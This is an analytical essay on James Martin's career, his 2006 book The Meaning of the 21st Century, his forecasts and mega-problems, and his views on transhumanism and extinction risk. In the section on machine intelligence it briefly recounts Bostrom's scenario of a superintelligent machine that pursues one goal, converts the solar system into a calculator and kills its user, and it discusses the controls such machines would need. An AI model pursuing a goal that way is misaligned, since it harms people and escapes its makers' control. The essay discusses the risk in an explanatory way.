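# James Martin, The Meaning of the 21st Century and the mission of the Oxford Martin School

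## James Martin's career and his turn to humanity's future

James Martin (1933–2013) was a British writer, lecturer and consultant on computing who devoted the last part of his life to the survival of civilisation. In *The Meaning of the 21st Century* (2006), he argued that this century will decide humanity's future. He also gave the University of Oxford what was then the largest gift in its history to found the James Martin 21st Century School, where researchers from different disciplines could work together on the century's problems. It took the name Oxford Martin School ("the School") in 2010.

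### Computers, books and seminars

Martin grew up in Ashby-de-la-Zouch, a small town in the English Midlands, the only child of a clerical worker. In 1950 he went to Keble College, Oxford, on a scholarship to read physics. *James Martin obituary* (Campbell-Kelly, 2013), published in the Guardian, gives the fullest account of these years and reports that he also attended lectures by the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Isaiah Berlin. After national service as an army engineering officer, he joined IBM in 1959.

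IBM was then building the first "real-time" business systems, which process each transaction as it comes in instead of in batches. The company sent Martin to New York to work on the first commercial one, Sabre, a seat-reservation system it was developing with American Airlines. He then returned to Europe to help airlines and banks adopt the technology, and eventually led the overall design of a worldwide reservation system for BOAC, the British state airline.

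The work convinced him that computers joined by telephone lines would change far more than airlines. He told Santamaria (2010), in *The Time Is Now*, that the president of IBM's international business called him in on Boxing Day 1962 and questioned him about this for the whole day. The president wanted to know whether it would really change the world or Martin was talking nonsense, and what IBM's part would be if it did.

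In the mid-1960s Martin moved to IBM's Systems Research Institute, an in-house university in New York, where he taught staff and customers. He was shy and at first a poor speaker, so he studied speaking technique until he could hold an audience's attention. His first textbook, *Programming Real-Time Computer Systems*, came out in 1965. (The Register's *British computing pioneer James Martin found dead in Bermuda sea* (2013) dates his publishing from 1961 but doesn't name a book.) Over the next twenty years he published more than 60 other textbooks with the same publisher, Prentice Hall. He wrote 104 books in all, according to Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin, 1933* (2013), and for 25 years nobody sold more books on computing. IBM did not usually let employees profit from royalties, but it made an exception for him.

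The larger fortune came from lecturing. In 1977 Martin took a year off from IBM, toured the world talking to executives about the coming computer revolution, and earned a million dollars. He did not return to IBM, and from then on he ran five-day seminars. The Independent's *The $100 man* (2011) describes hundreds of executives at each one, paying several thousand dollars a head. At those rates, a good week could bring in roughly a million dollars before costs. The interviewer asked whether lecturing could explain gifts of $150 million. Martin said that Oxford had needed to know too, and that nearly all the money came from seminars, books and videos, each of which helped sell the next, with only a little from software licences.

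Martin also set up a consultancy, James Martin Associates, in London in 1981. It sold a method called "information engineering" for planning and building very large company software systems, and grew over two decades into an international firm, later renamed Headstrong. *The wired society*, Dearlove's interview for London Business School, lists AT&T, Xerox and IBM among the companies Martin advised, along with the British government, which consulted him on restructuring telecommunications. He sat on a software advisory board at the US Department of Defense. The trade magazine Computerworld once ranked him fourth among the 25 people who had most influenced computing.

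### *The Wired Society* and its forecasts

Most people outside the industry who knew of Martin knew him through *The wired society* (Martin, 1978), which described for general readers what would happen once ordinary people had access to computer networks. Sources date it to 1977 or 1978, probably because he wrote it during his year away from IBM and Prentice Hall copyrighted it the following year. The book sold internationally and brought him a Pulitzer Prize nomination. A second edition came out in 1981 as *Telematic Society*.

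Several of its forecasts were specific and good. The Los Angeles Times' *James Martin dies at 79* picks out telecommuting, e-commerce, fax machines and cable networks that would work as electronic "highways". Buying goods over a network was a strange idea in 1978 and is now routine. Working from home spread much later than the technology allowed, and became normal for most office staff only with the pandemic of 2020. Fax machines became common but have since largely disappeared. However, the obituary writer chose these examples in hindsight, and such lists tend to leave out forecasts that failed.

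What Martin got wrong is easier to find in writing from the time. Webster and Robins (1979), in *Mass communications and "information technology"*, attacked him from the left as "the ideologue of the 'wired society'". They quoted his hope that people could now build a world "without pollution, without massive destruction of nature's beauty, without human drudgery", under what he called a "satellite age democracy". They complained that he expected better information to solve problems that come from the distribution of power, and that the corporations then fighting to control the new networks were the likely winners.

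Nearly half a century later, the networks exist, but pollution and drudgery remain. Strictly, Martin had written about what could be built, so this was more a failed hope than a failed prediction. But the critics had found a real weakness. They were also right that large companies would dominate the networks, though IBM and Xerox did not become the main ones.

On timing he was often early. Campbell-Kelly credits the book with predicting that by 2000 global information networks would girdle the world and everybody would use them. The networks did exist by 2000, but most of the world's population had never been online. The same thing shows up in another of his books from this period, *Future Developments in Telecommunications* (1977), which set out a scenario with approximate dates. The Independent's interviewer read it in Martin's guest bedroom and was impressed:

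- Late in the 1980s, many people would work from home.
- In the early 1990s, most shopping would take place on home computer screens, American newspapers would stop printing, and at least one cable channel would carry news around the clock.
- Later in that decade, most people would carry a portable radio telephone, and would look over possible dates on their screens at home.
- Fashionable young women would wear wristwatches made in orbit, and mining would have begun on the Moon.

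The news channel arrived ahead of schedule. Mobile phones and online dating came more or less as described, within a decade or so of his dates. But most shopping still does not happen on screens, American newspapers still print, and nobody mines the Moon. Martin had hedged in a preamble, calling the scenario "not a forecast but a statement of what is likely to be possible". He seems to have been better at foreseeing what engineers would be able to build than at predicting whether people would want it, pay for it or organise themselves around it.

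Martin told Santamaria that in the 1980s he used to wander around India feeling that there was no hope and that nothing would change, and that he had been "completely wrong". In an interview with Newman (2010), *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure*, he said that he had no crystal ball and simply looked at the facts and "the logical steps those facts will lead to". This method works best in fields such as electronics, where one step tends to follow from another, and less well for a country's politics and schooling, which are much less orderly.

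Martin's earlier predictions were used to support his later ones. When the magazine Discover profiled him in 2001, it introduced his new predictions by noting that he had foreseen the internet in the 1970s. Techdirt's *Predicting The Far Out Future* (2001) recommended the article but objected to the implication that readers should therefore believe him. A Techdirt reader quoted one of the new predictions, which was that in as little as ten years "breeding factories" the size of a car plant, full of supercomputers, would "dot the Earth". Very large computer halls were built, but factories for breeding software had not spread across the world by 2011.

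### Why he turned to global dangers

Campbell-Kelly dates the change to around 1990, when Martin became increasingly worried about climate change, political and financial instability, nuclear proliferation and world poverty. MoneyWeek's *Profile of James Martin* draws on an article by Ian Goldin, then the School's director, who found that Martin was already giving warnings that went well beyond technology in the 1980s. Martin's *Technology's Crucible* (1987) contained a scenario in which Arab terrorists launch a major attack on New York.

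Martin said his travels led him to think about humanity's future. He lectured around the world and met leaders of governments and companies, and he came to think that the planet had huge problems that would get worse. He listed them for Santamaria: too many people, too little water, a damaged climate, and three billion people living on less than two dollars a day in a world with very advanced technology. He also worried that this technology could do as much harm as good.

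The other account starts with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Martin was in Hong Kong, due to speak the next morning to several thousand executives at a computer conference, and he spent the night rewriting his talk. When he finished speaking, he asked for questions. Nobody raised a hand, so he said he would not leave the stage until somebody did. One man then asked about the licence-management features of IBM's new 64-bit operating system. Martin later said this was when he knew he had to leave the details of the technology industry and work on human survival.

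*Oxford University's largest private donor found dead*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, traces the School's origin to these attacks. It quotes Martin's remark that he was "getting more and more concerned about the problems of the planet" as support. But the remark comes from an interview with The Independent in which he was describing what he had seen over years of travelling, so it better supports the account of a gradual change. Martin, a professional lecturer who knew how effective a good anecdote could be, is also the source for the Hong Kong episode.

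Still, the two accounts are compatible. Whatever he felt in 1990, he kept writing for business. *Dr James Martin* (Williamson, 2013) recounts that his hundredth book, *Cybercorp*, published in 1996, was about the opportunities the web would open to companies. His book on humanity's future and the School both came after 2001. Most likely, the worry built up over ten or fifteen years and the attacks made him act on it.

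Martin's main fear was a catastrophe that fell short of human extinction. "Two thirds of humanity may not survive, but the richer nations will", he said in The Royal Gazette's *Bermuda is well-placed to ride out the 'make or break' century*, adding that he saw no challenge to the survival of the species. Philosophers use "existential risk" for a risk that could end the human species or, in Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider sense, permanently destroy its potential. The catastrophe Martin feared would be existential in Bostrom's sense only if the survivors could never recover, and Martin thought that a new renaissance might follow by the end of the century.

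### The contract, the School, the book and the film

The School opened before the book was published, although the book reads like a manifesto for it. *A Guru for the 21st Century* (Publishers Weekly, July 2004) reported that the American publisher Riverhead had bought *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, then subtitled *Humanity's Greatest Challenge*, for a six-figure sum. The book was to examine the trends most likely to affect the century, many of them for the worse, and offer a blueprint for changing course. A four-part public television series narrated by Martin was to air at the same time as the book's release, in autumn 2005.

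Meanwhile Martin was looking for a university. He considered Harvard, Yale and Stanford, but suspected that an American university would turn the project into engineering and neglect philosophy and the effects on society. Oxford had more philosophers than anywhere else, he said, and its scientists talked to them. The university's new vice-chancellor, John Hood, came from business and not from academic life. He stayed for a week at Martin's house on Agar's Island, the small island in Bermuda that Martin had bought in 1997, and the two men worked out what the School might look like. It was founded in June 2005 with $100 million from Martin. (Williamson dates the gift itself to 2004.)

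The book came out in August 2006, about a year later than planned and with a new subtitle, *A Vital Blueprint for Ensuring Our Future*. The School's first researchers had started work more than a year earlier, though Martin had outlined the book before the School existed.

The television series became a one-hour film. Martin had interviewed 70 or 80 scientists and public figures, among them the astronomer Martin Rees and the US senator John McCain, and had filmed many of the conversations. Singularity Weblog's *James Martin's The Meaning Of The 21st Century* (2010) also lists Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among those who appear. The actor Michael Douglas, then a neighbour in Bermuda, saw the film and offered to narrate it. The film probably came out after the book, although Williamson has them coming out together. Oxford Martin School's *Michael Douglas Narrates Martin Documentary*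 (2010), published that October, describes the film as recently released online, and The Independent describes Martin editing his interviews over a number of years.

Martin also gave money to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, which does research and training meant to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction. Campbell-Kelly says that Martin founded the centre and calls it his first response to the world's problems. But according to Middlebury College, the parent of the Monterey institute, Martin made an endowed gift in 2007, two years after the School was founded, to an existing centre that was renamed after him.

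Martin's last book, *The War and Peace of the Nuclear Age*, was also about that threat. In mid-June 2013 he gave the opening talk at Global Future 2045, a congress in New York on life extension and the merging of people with machines. Robohub's *Paradigm shift* (2013), by a member of the audience, reports his message that people were wholly unprepared for the changes ahead, and that if they did not correct their mistakes, nature would do it brutally. On 24 June, aged 79, he had a heart attack while swimming off Agar's Island and drowned. He had finished the book's manuscript, and his widow, Lillian, said in The New York Times' *James Martin, Technology Consultant and Oxford Benefactor* (2013) that she would put it online free of charge, but it does not appear to have come out.

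## Martin's argument that this century decides humanity's future

The warnings Martin gave in New York in 2013 rested on an argument he had published seven years earlier in *The Meaning of the 21st Century*. The book's opening chapter, which he revised after the first printing, presents it most clearly. In outline, he argues that some trends have so much momentum that we can already see where they lead, and that together they lead into a very dangerous period in the middle of this century. Inexpensive, well-chosen actions could deflect most of the harmful trends, but the people in power gain little by taking them. He concludes that the young must learn the whole picture and force the change themselves.

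### Trends, the canyon and the levers

In the 2006 edition, excerpted in the blog post *21st Century Thinking* (2016), Martin called trends that are very hard to stop "momentum trends". In the revised chapter he called them "freight-train trends". He counted about a hundred of them. His standard example is population growth. Once planners have estimated the future population, they can work out how much food and water it will need. Other examples are the decline of ocean fisheries, the build-up of greenhouse gases and the rise in productivity. He put the steady improvement of technologies such as computer chips in a separate class, though he thought much of it was inevitable too.

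These trends give only a "skeleton of the future". Martin accepted that surprises happen, but argued that only an enormous one can change a momentum trend. The attacks of 11 September 2001 barely showed on most of the curves, whereas the First World War ended an era. He thought some surprises were close to certain, including a lethal flu. He expected governments to impose quarantines and halt air travel, and supply chains to break. The 2020 pandemic went much like that, though the virus was a coronavirus rather than flu.

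Martin compares the meeting of these trends to a canyon. Humanity is on a raft, heading down a river that narrows halfway. At the narrowest point, the population is at its highest and resources are under the greatest strain. The current, which represents technology, keeps getting faster. He worried about how one trend feeds another. A new class of consumers, soon to number four billion, wants to eat more meat. Meat takes grain, and each ton of grain takes about a thousand tons of water. People already use some 160 billion tons more water each year than rain replaces, enough by Martin's ratio to grow 160 million tons of grain. He expected famine, migration and war when wells run dry in poor countries, while terrible weapons are getting cheaper.

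Martin contrasted this with leverage factors, which are "small and politically achievable actions" with very large effects. One example is teaching women in poor countries to read, because women who can read tend to have fewer children. His best historical case is the eradication of smallpox. Health workers went country by country, vaccinating everyone in a ring around each outbreak, and the last natural case came in 1977. Leverage factors can also cause harm. The Soviet Union saw that eradication would leave the world without immunity to smallpox, and secretly built a plant that could make up to 100 tons of the virus a year.

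Martin gave three reasons why nobody pulls such levers. The first was short horizons, as politicians look to the next election and executives to this quarter's results. The second was money. He put the world's known oil reserves at about a trillion barrels, worth very roughly $60 trillion at the prices of the time, and a serious move away from oil would mean abandoning much of that. But "above all" he blamed ignorance, so his remedy starts with education.

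### Why sustainability is not enough

For Martin, sustainability is living within the planet's means. A fully sustainable society could still destroy itself with nuclear weapons or an engineered pathogen, so he wanted people to think about "survivability", which also requires control over the most extreme technologies.

In a thought experiment, Martin imagined technology gaining power for another thousand years. He argued that it would eventually become too dangerous to live with unless people deliberately controlled it, and that it would "probably" reach that point this century. He compared humanity to a teenager learning to drive in a Lamborghini. Humanity has to pass the test and write a Highway Code, and if it can handle this car, it will probably handle later ones. Martin therefore thought the century was decisive as well as dangerous, because those who get through it will have learned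 how to survive for good.

The thought experiment gives a reason to expect such a moment at some time, but no reason to expect it before 2100. Martin based the date on technologies he expected, such as computers that surpass human intelligence, and those predictions need separate arguments. It is also unclear whether a civilisation can learn to survive once and for all. Nuclear weapons have needed careful handling for eighty years, but people cannot learn from that experience how to handle an engineered virus.

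The Transition Generation, those who were at school or starting out in the early 2000s, have to pass the test. Martin gave them the job of getting humanity "through the canyon with as little mayhem as possible". He wanted them all to learn how the problems connect, which schools did not teach. They were then to bring this long view to research, business and government, agree on rules for dangerous technologies, and debate what kind of civilisation the new power should serve. He didn't expect them to protest in the streets, which he called "the protest model of the 20th century". He was at least partly wrong about this, since millions of school pupils walked out of class over climate change in 2019.

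The timing is a worse difficulty. Martin wrote that action on the climate was needed "now, not in a decade's time", but someone who was 15 in 2006 is 35 in 2026 and will be 59 in 2050. Few of that generation could hold real power before the 2030s, so the early decisions, which he thought the cheapest and most valuable, had to be made by the leaders he had given up on.

### The mega-problems

The book has four parts. Part 1 describes the trouble ahead, from overpopulation to destitute nations and the climate, and Part 2 the new technologies, including ones that could alter human beings. Part 3 opens with the chapter on the meaning of the century and goes on to corporations, terrorism and scenarios for the world. Part 4 turns to the civilisation that might lie beyond the canyon. The revised first chapter also contains a numbered list of sixteen mega-problems:

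1. Global warming
2. Excessive population growth
3. Water shortages
4. Destruction of life in the oceans
5. Mass famine in badly organised countries
6. The spread of deserts
7. Pandemics
8. Extreme poverty
9. The growth of shanty cities
10. Unstoppable global migration
11. Terrorists and other non-state groups with nuclear or biological weapons
12. Violent religious extremism
13. Runaway computer intelligence
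14. War that could end civilisation
15. Risks to the existence of *Homo sapiens*, for example from scientific experiments
16. A new dark age

Some of the sixteen problems were already happening, some were remote possibilities, and the last is what might follow if many of the others happened together. Martin thought number 15 was perhaps the worst and the least probable. He believed that no country could solve any of the sixteen alone, and that many of the solutions are connected because the problems are.

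Accounts differ on the number of mega-problems. Some give seventeen, while Le Pla, in *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, a friendly review for a New Zealand management magazine, counted "15 key challenges". A separate list adds to the confusion because Martin (2007), in *The 17 Great Challenges of the Twenty-First Century*, adapted his book into a set of tasks. These overlap with the mega-problems but include hopeful ones, such as cultivating creativity and helping people to reach their potential.

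### Twelve times richer

One of Martin's momentum trends is good news. American productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2005, and some economists expected around 2.5% over the long run. Growth compounds, so after a century at that rate income is

1.025^100 ≈ 11.8

times what it was at the start, or about twelve times. For China, which began from a lower base, he expected a factor of twenty, and that takes a rate of only about 3%. The result depends heavily on the rate. At 1.5% a year the factor is just over four.

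Martin believed that people were already using more water, soil and forest than nature could replace. If the whole world became twelve times richer in the way that Americans were rich in 2006, and each dollar of income still used the same amount of resources, demand on the planet would also rise twelvefold, even without population growth. To keep demand from rising, resource use per dollar would have to fall by about 2.4% every year for a century. Without that reduction, even the slower rate of growth would quadruple demand.

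So Martin had to either give up the growth or change what it consisted of. He chose the second and proposed what he called eco-affluence, a rich way of life that uses no more than the environment can supply. His examples include opera, orchid breeding, paragliding, virtual-reality games and life in a beautiful, well-run city. He wanted eco-affluence to become fashionable early in the rise of the new consumer class, before four billion people adopted the American version of affluence.

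This idea keeps his hopeful ending from contradicting his warnings, but it describes what has to happen without showing that it can. For example, a person who loves opera may also fly to Milan to hear it. The blog post *Definitions of "Eco-Affluence"* (2009) compares Martin with Jack Hollander of the University of California at Berkeley, who believed that societies protect the environment more as they get richer. If Hollander was right, growth helps solve many of the environmental problems it causes, but Martin didn't think the world could wait for that.

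### How the forecasts have turned out

Population should be the easiest test, because Martin used it as his model example of a foreseeable trend. He expected a peak of about 8.9 billion in mid-century, but warned that the figure was very uncertain. The UN's most recent projections (UN 2024) show the population rising from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Compared with these projections, Martin's peak was about 1.4 billion too low and 35 years too early. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) also puts the peak at around 2080 in its central scenario.

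Other forecasters have recently returned to almost exactly his numbers. In *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie says the world population could peak at 8.9 billion by 2053. The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue in *Terra Incognita* that humanity has probably already dropped below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population steady. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) reports in *新研究* (*New Research*, 2026) that their model gives a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056. The UN has moved in this direction too. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance of a peak before 2100, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

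So Martin may turn out to be right, but the disagreement among forecasters counts against his method. Population is fairly predictable for twenty or thirty years because most of the future mothers are already alive. The peak depends on how many children people choose to have after that, and serious forecasters in 2026 differ by more than a billion people on its size and by about thirty years on its date.

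The new work also bears on education, Martin's favourite way to lower birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and territories and found that fertility has lately fallen most outside the rich countries, and most among women with little money or schooling. Education can still lower birth rates where they are high, and it is worth having anyway. But it can't be the main reason births are now falling fastest among the women who have had the least of it. They conjecture that modern life itself makes a third child harder to have and childlessness easier. They worry about a shrinking world population, which is not among Martin's sixteen mega-problems.

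Martin misstated how many fish are left in the oceans. He wrote in his list that only 10% of edible fish remain, and in the 2007 article that people have caught 90% of them. The figure almost certainly comes from Myers and Worm (2003), who estimated in *Rapid Worldwide Depletion of Predatory Fish Communities* that the biomass of large predatory fish, such as tuna and cod, had fallen to about a tenth of its level before industrial fishing. That estimate doesn't cover smaller edible fish such as sardines, herring and anchovies. Other fisheries scientists disputed even the narrower estimate. Hampton and colleagues (2005) argued in *Decline of Pacific Tuna Populations Exaggerated?* that early catch rates were a poor guide to how many tuna there had been.

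If a tenth of all edible fish had been left in 2006, and that share had been dropping fast, catches should have collapsed by now. Instead, the world's marine catch has stayed near 80 million tonnes a year. Martin exaggerated the decline, but he was right that fish stocks were declining. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reported in 2025 that fishing fleets were overexploiting about 35% of the stocks it assesses, compared with 10% in 1974.

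Martin's best prediction was about China. The biggest leverage factor he could think of was a decision by the Chinese government to develop every product that could limit climate damage and make it at the world's lowest cost. He named solar panels, wind generators and clean cars, and predicted that rich countries would be too tied to their old industries to compete. By 2022, China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels, according to the International Energy Agency. China also built over 70% of the electric cars made in 2024, according to the agency's *Global EV Outlook 2025*. In 2025 China installed more than 300 gigawatts of solar power, and almost half of the new vehicles sold there were electric or plug-in hybrids. It exported about 2.6 million such vehicles that year, roughly twice as many as in 2024.

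Martin was less accurate about the technology. He expected fuel cells and a hydrogen economy, but the cars run on batteries. He had reason to say that China could make the problem either worse or better, because it has done both, and it still burns more coal than the rest of the world combined.

The success also fits poorly with his idea of a leverage factor, which was supposed to be a small action. Kennedy (2024) estimated in *The Chinese EV Dilemma* that China's government had spent about $230 billion supporting electric vehicles since 2009, which is closer to an industrial strategy than to a catalyst. The spending may well have been worthwhile, but it is little help in judging whether cheap leverage factors exist for the other fifteen problems.

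### The reviewers' objections

Many reviewers thought Martin had tried to cover too much. Publishers Weekly's *The Meaning of the 21st Century* called the book "sometimes scatterbrained" and thought he should have made it two or three books. The reviewer remarked that the book proved Martin's own claim that human intelligence is broad but shallow. A British bioethics website's review, also titled *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, admired the breadth but found some subjects simplistic, and warned that readers who knew a field well might be annoyed. However, Penguin's *James Martin* quotes Sir Crispin Tickell, a former British diplomat and environmental adviser, praising "the sheer scope of the book". Tickell was hardly a detached reader, since Martin quotes him in the revised chapter as an authority on China.

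Martin's argument gives him a good reason to write a broad book. The problems feed one another, so a specialist who sees only water or only terrorism will miss both the danger and the best place to act. But this doesn't excuse getting individual problems wrong, since anyone deciding where to act needs to know, for instance, which fish are running out.

A harder complaint is that Martin does not say who would carry out his remedies. The Independent's review, *The Meaning of the 21st Century, by James Martin*, is headlined "We're all doomed unless: what, exactly?", and the reviewer wondered how seriously to take the "unless". The bioethics reviewer found it contradictory that Martin disliked large bureaucratic governments yet wanted governments to collect vast amounts of data and impose environmental limits.

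He did have some answers. He defined leverage factors as politically achievable, expected companies to do much of the work, and thought a catastrophe might frighten a government into acting. For China, he identified who would act and said they would do it for profit, and he was right. He identified no such actor for the poorest countries. Distinguishing the right thing to do from what was most likely to happen, he wrote that rich nations could lift the destitute onto the ladder of development at a cost they would barely notice, but predicted that they wouldn't and that these countries would spiral downwards.

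Martin's diagnosis of the mega-problems fits badly with the rest of the chapter. He wrote that most of them come from "bad management and absence of foresight", and that the cure is the excellent management found in the best companies. But an oil company that protects its share of $60 trillion is not badly managed, because its executives are doing what Martin himself says is their job, which is to please shareholders. Better managers with the same incentives would defend the oil more skilfully. Webster and Robins had made much the same complaint about his work in 1979.

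Martin's best reply is his remark that brilliant management goes where profits are large, and so neglects the giant problems. On this reading, the fault lies in financial incentives, and the task is to make solving these problems profitable. China did this with solar panels and electric cars. It is much harder to see who would make money from teaching women in destitute countries to read, or from keeping dangerous pathogens out of reach. For problems like these, Martin was relying on the Transition Generation to care enough to act without a profit.

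## Martin on superhuman machines, altered humans and extinction

Martin thought the Transition Generation would have to deal with more than shortages and weapons. He wrote that beyond the canyon, humanity would meet "a different type of turbulence", in which computers race far ahead of human intelligence and people gain the power to redesign themselves. He looked forward to much of this, but he also thought that technology could now, for the first time, wipe out humanity.

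### An intelligence unlike ours

Martin's ideas about machine intelligence go back at least to his 2000 book *After the Internet*, where he argued that computers were developing an "alien" intelligence, quite different from human thought and more powerful within a small area. He drew a similar contrast in *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, in a passage quoted by Publishers Weekly, saying that human intelligence is broad but shallow while a machine's is narrow but "can be miles deep".

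Martin told Santamaria that he expected such machines to "breed" their own software. The computer produces many variants of a program, keeps the ones that do the job best and makes new variants from those. Nobody has to understand the resulting program for it to work. The Singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve their own intelligence at a rapidly accelerating rate. A computer more capable than people designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and the steps get shorter if each computer works faster than the last. Martin considered this inevitable. In his 2007 list of challenges, he placed it "decades from now" and added that people would need technical controls to make sure that machines act in our best interests.

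He did not describe the controls there. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, explains more clearly why anyone would need them. Bostrom imagines people asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked, because its makers gave it one goal and left out everything else they cared about. The controls would therefore have to cover the machine's goals as well as its off switch. Martin also did not say whose interests he meant by "ours". He told Newman that corporations would become richer and more powerful than countries, and corporations would presumably build the machines.

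By 2010 Martin was dismissive of the more dramatic versions of the Singularity. He told Santamaria that most writers on the subject expect runaway intelligence to arrive very suddenly, and said "I don't really believe in this doomsday view". He expected many transitions, in different fields at different times, with people and machines working closely together. That is plausible if machine intelligence is narrow, since a machine that is brilliant at chemistry need not speed up anything else, but much less so if one system is good at most things, including designing its successor. It is also hard to reconcile with his own list of mega-problems, in which machines become more intelligent "at electronic speed".

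### Altered humans and the wisdom gap

Transhumanism is the view that people may or should use technology to change human bodies and minds radically. Martin thought the power to do so was enough by itself to give this century a special meaning. He expected longer lives, faster learning and direct links between brains and supercomputers. The most speculative device he described to Santamaria was a transponder small enough to reach brain cells through the bloodstream. It would let people communicate wirelessly with the internet and other brains.

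Martin thought the alteration of humans would start with medicine. Doctors would map the brain to treat depression or Parkinson's disease, and healthy people would then want improvements too. He answered the objection that altered genes pass to all one's descendants by saying that doctors could put the new genes on an extra, 24th chromosome, which children would not inherit. But a child could inherit the chromosome if it reached a parent's egg or sperm cells. Martin was also wrong to call inserting one "very easy". Researchers had put artificial chromosomes into cultured cells and mice, but not into patients.

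Martin dismissed copying a mind into a computer as fantasy, citing the physicist Roger Penrose, and said that anyone who wants to understand the future has to know what is possible in engineering. He seems to have applied this test unevenly, since he accepted brain-to-brain communication but rejected mind uploading largely on Penrose's authority.

Martin worried that the technology would divide people, with "extreme differences" between those who had it and those who didn't. He also told Newman that many jobs would become so complex that only a few people with long training could do them, and that these people would earn very high salaries. If they can buy better brains for their children, inequality in income and inequality in ability make each other worse. Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had already warned that people who re-engineered themselves into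 separate and unequal species would threaten the equality that democracy depends on. Martin wanted the changes to come without harm overall, but his list includes no way to share them out.

Martin traced much of the danger to a gap between skill and wisdom. Science and technology accelerate while wisdom does not, and the gap widens because skill makes people rich. The brightest people are busy with urgent and ever more complex work, and rarely ask why they are doing it or what it will lead to. This is one of his better ideas, because it explains how a civilisation full of intelligent people can drift into danger. But he made wisdom sound simpler than it is. He wrote in the book that knowing the right thing to do is largely a matter of "deep common sense". That may be true of feeding hungry children, but it is not much help to parents deciding whether to alter a daughter's intelligence, and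 Martin himself expected transhumanism to start major ethical arguments.

### Speeding up the best and suppressing the worst

Martin's working rule in the meantime was to accelerate the best technologies and suppress the worst. He compared technology to an avalanche that began with the Industrial Revolution and would probably gather force for centuries. People can use almost any technology for good or for evil, and as technology becomes more powerful, its best and worst uses become more extreme, so the rule matters more. He wanted clean energy sooner, and he wanted to stop, if possible, technologies that help weapons of mass destruction to spread.

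Bostrom had proposed nearly the same thing four years before the book, calling it "differential technological development". He paid more attention to timing. He thought that nobody could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, at least not everywhere, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating robots could be fatal. But governments and funders can affect which technology arrives first. In biology, that means having vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ready before many people can make new pathogens.

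Joy wanted to go further and give up the most dangerous research altogether, which he called relinquishment. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics frightened him because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could cause a catastrophe. He rejected racing ahead with defences because he thought a shield powerful enough to work would be about as dangerous as the weapon. His precedent was America's decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty but later built its secret smallpox plant. Biological weapons also had no commercial market, whereas gene technology and robots have enormous ones. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable, and he called for ethical guidelines and responsible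 oversight.

Others wanted far fewer restraints. The philosopher Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) gives high priority to the freedom to innovate, and asks anyone proposing a restriction to count the lost opportunities as fully as the direct effects. He still weighed risks, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further. In a manifesto quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that blocking an AI that would have prevented deaths is "a form of murder". Fortune's writer asked about the lives that AI could end.

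Andreessen is right that delay can have victims, and Martin's rule allows for this by speeding up the technologies that save them. But the rule requires somebody to know in advance which technologies to speed up. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Pest control would have looked like one of the good technologies. Machine intelligence is even harder to classify. Bostrom thought a badly programmed superintelligence might kill everybody, but he also wanted a superintelligence early because it could help with the other dangers. The rule probably works better for particular projects than for whole fields.

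Enforcing it also means watching people. Joy admitted that checking on laboratories and companies would reduce privacy and freedom of action. Martin took this much more lightly. The British bioethics website's reviewer quoted his suggestion that "the public may be divided into security categories", which he thought contentious today but perhaps not in the future. Martin did write that the law should help to guard privacy, but the reviewer found no real discussion of the risks of storing so much data about people, and judged that here his optimism "comes across as careless". This criticism is fair, particularly because the same categories would be very useful to a government that wanted to suppress its critics.

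Martin continued to argue that people could steer technology. In February 2011 he discussed the promises and risks of genetics, robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology in an hour-long interview with Singularity Weblog, titled *We Can Control Accelerating Technology*.

### The odds of extinction

In 2007 Martin defined an existential risk as one that could "terminate Homo sapiens", and gave the release of a dangerous modified pathogen as an example. Bostrom's broader definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth and includes the permanent loss of its potential. A permanent world dictatorship could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Martin's. A dark age that ended after three centuries would meet neither, although Martin lists a new dark age among his mega-problems.

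Transhumanism is the oddest case for Martin's definition. If people gradually turned themselves into another, happier species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, and the definition, taken literally, would count that as an existential catastrophe. Martin can't have meant this, since he thought transhumanism could lead to a civilisation "far more advanced than today's". Bostrom's definition avoids the problem, and Martin could easily have come across it. Bostrom's research group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), lists an interview that Martin conducted for American public television on transhumanism and scenarios for human extinction.

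Martin relied on the astronomer Martin Rees for the probability of extinction. In the revised first chapter, he wrote that Rees rates the odds of *Homo sapiens* surviving the century as "no better than fifty-fifty", and referred readers to Rees's book *Our Final Century*. But Rees was giving odds on the survival of civilisation, which could collapse and still leave hundreds of millions of people alive. Tickell (2003), in the review *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes him as giving even odds that "our present civilisation on earth" will last until 2100. Rees (2007), in *The Energy Challenge*, later described the figure as a guess about whether civilisation would reach 2100 "without a disastrous setback".

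The mistake was easy to make, because the subtitle of Rees's book was *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. QBD's *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, a bookseller's page, applies the even odds to "our species", and Microsoft's notice of a talk by Martin applies them to humanity. Rees also wrote about extinction. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) imagined millions of people each with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, where one person's error "could do us all in", though he suspected that things would fall apart before reaching that point. Still, Martin quotes Rees's fear of "an irreversible setback" to civilisation in the same paragraph as the odds, so he had reason to notice the difference.

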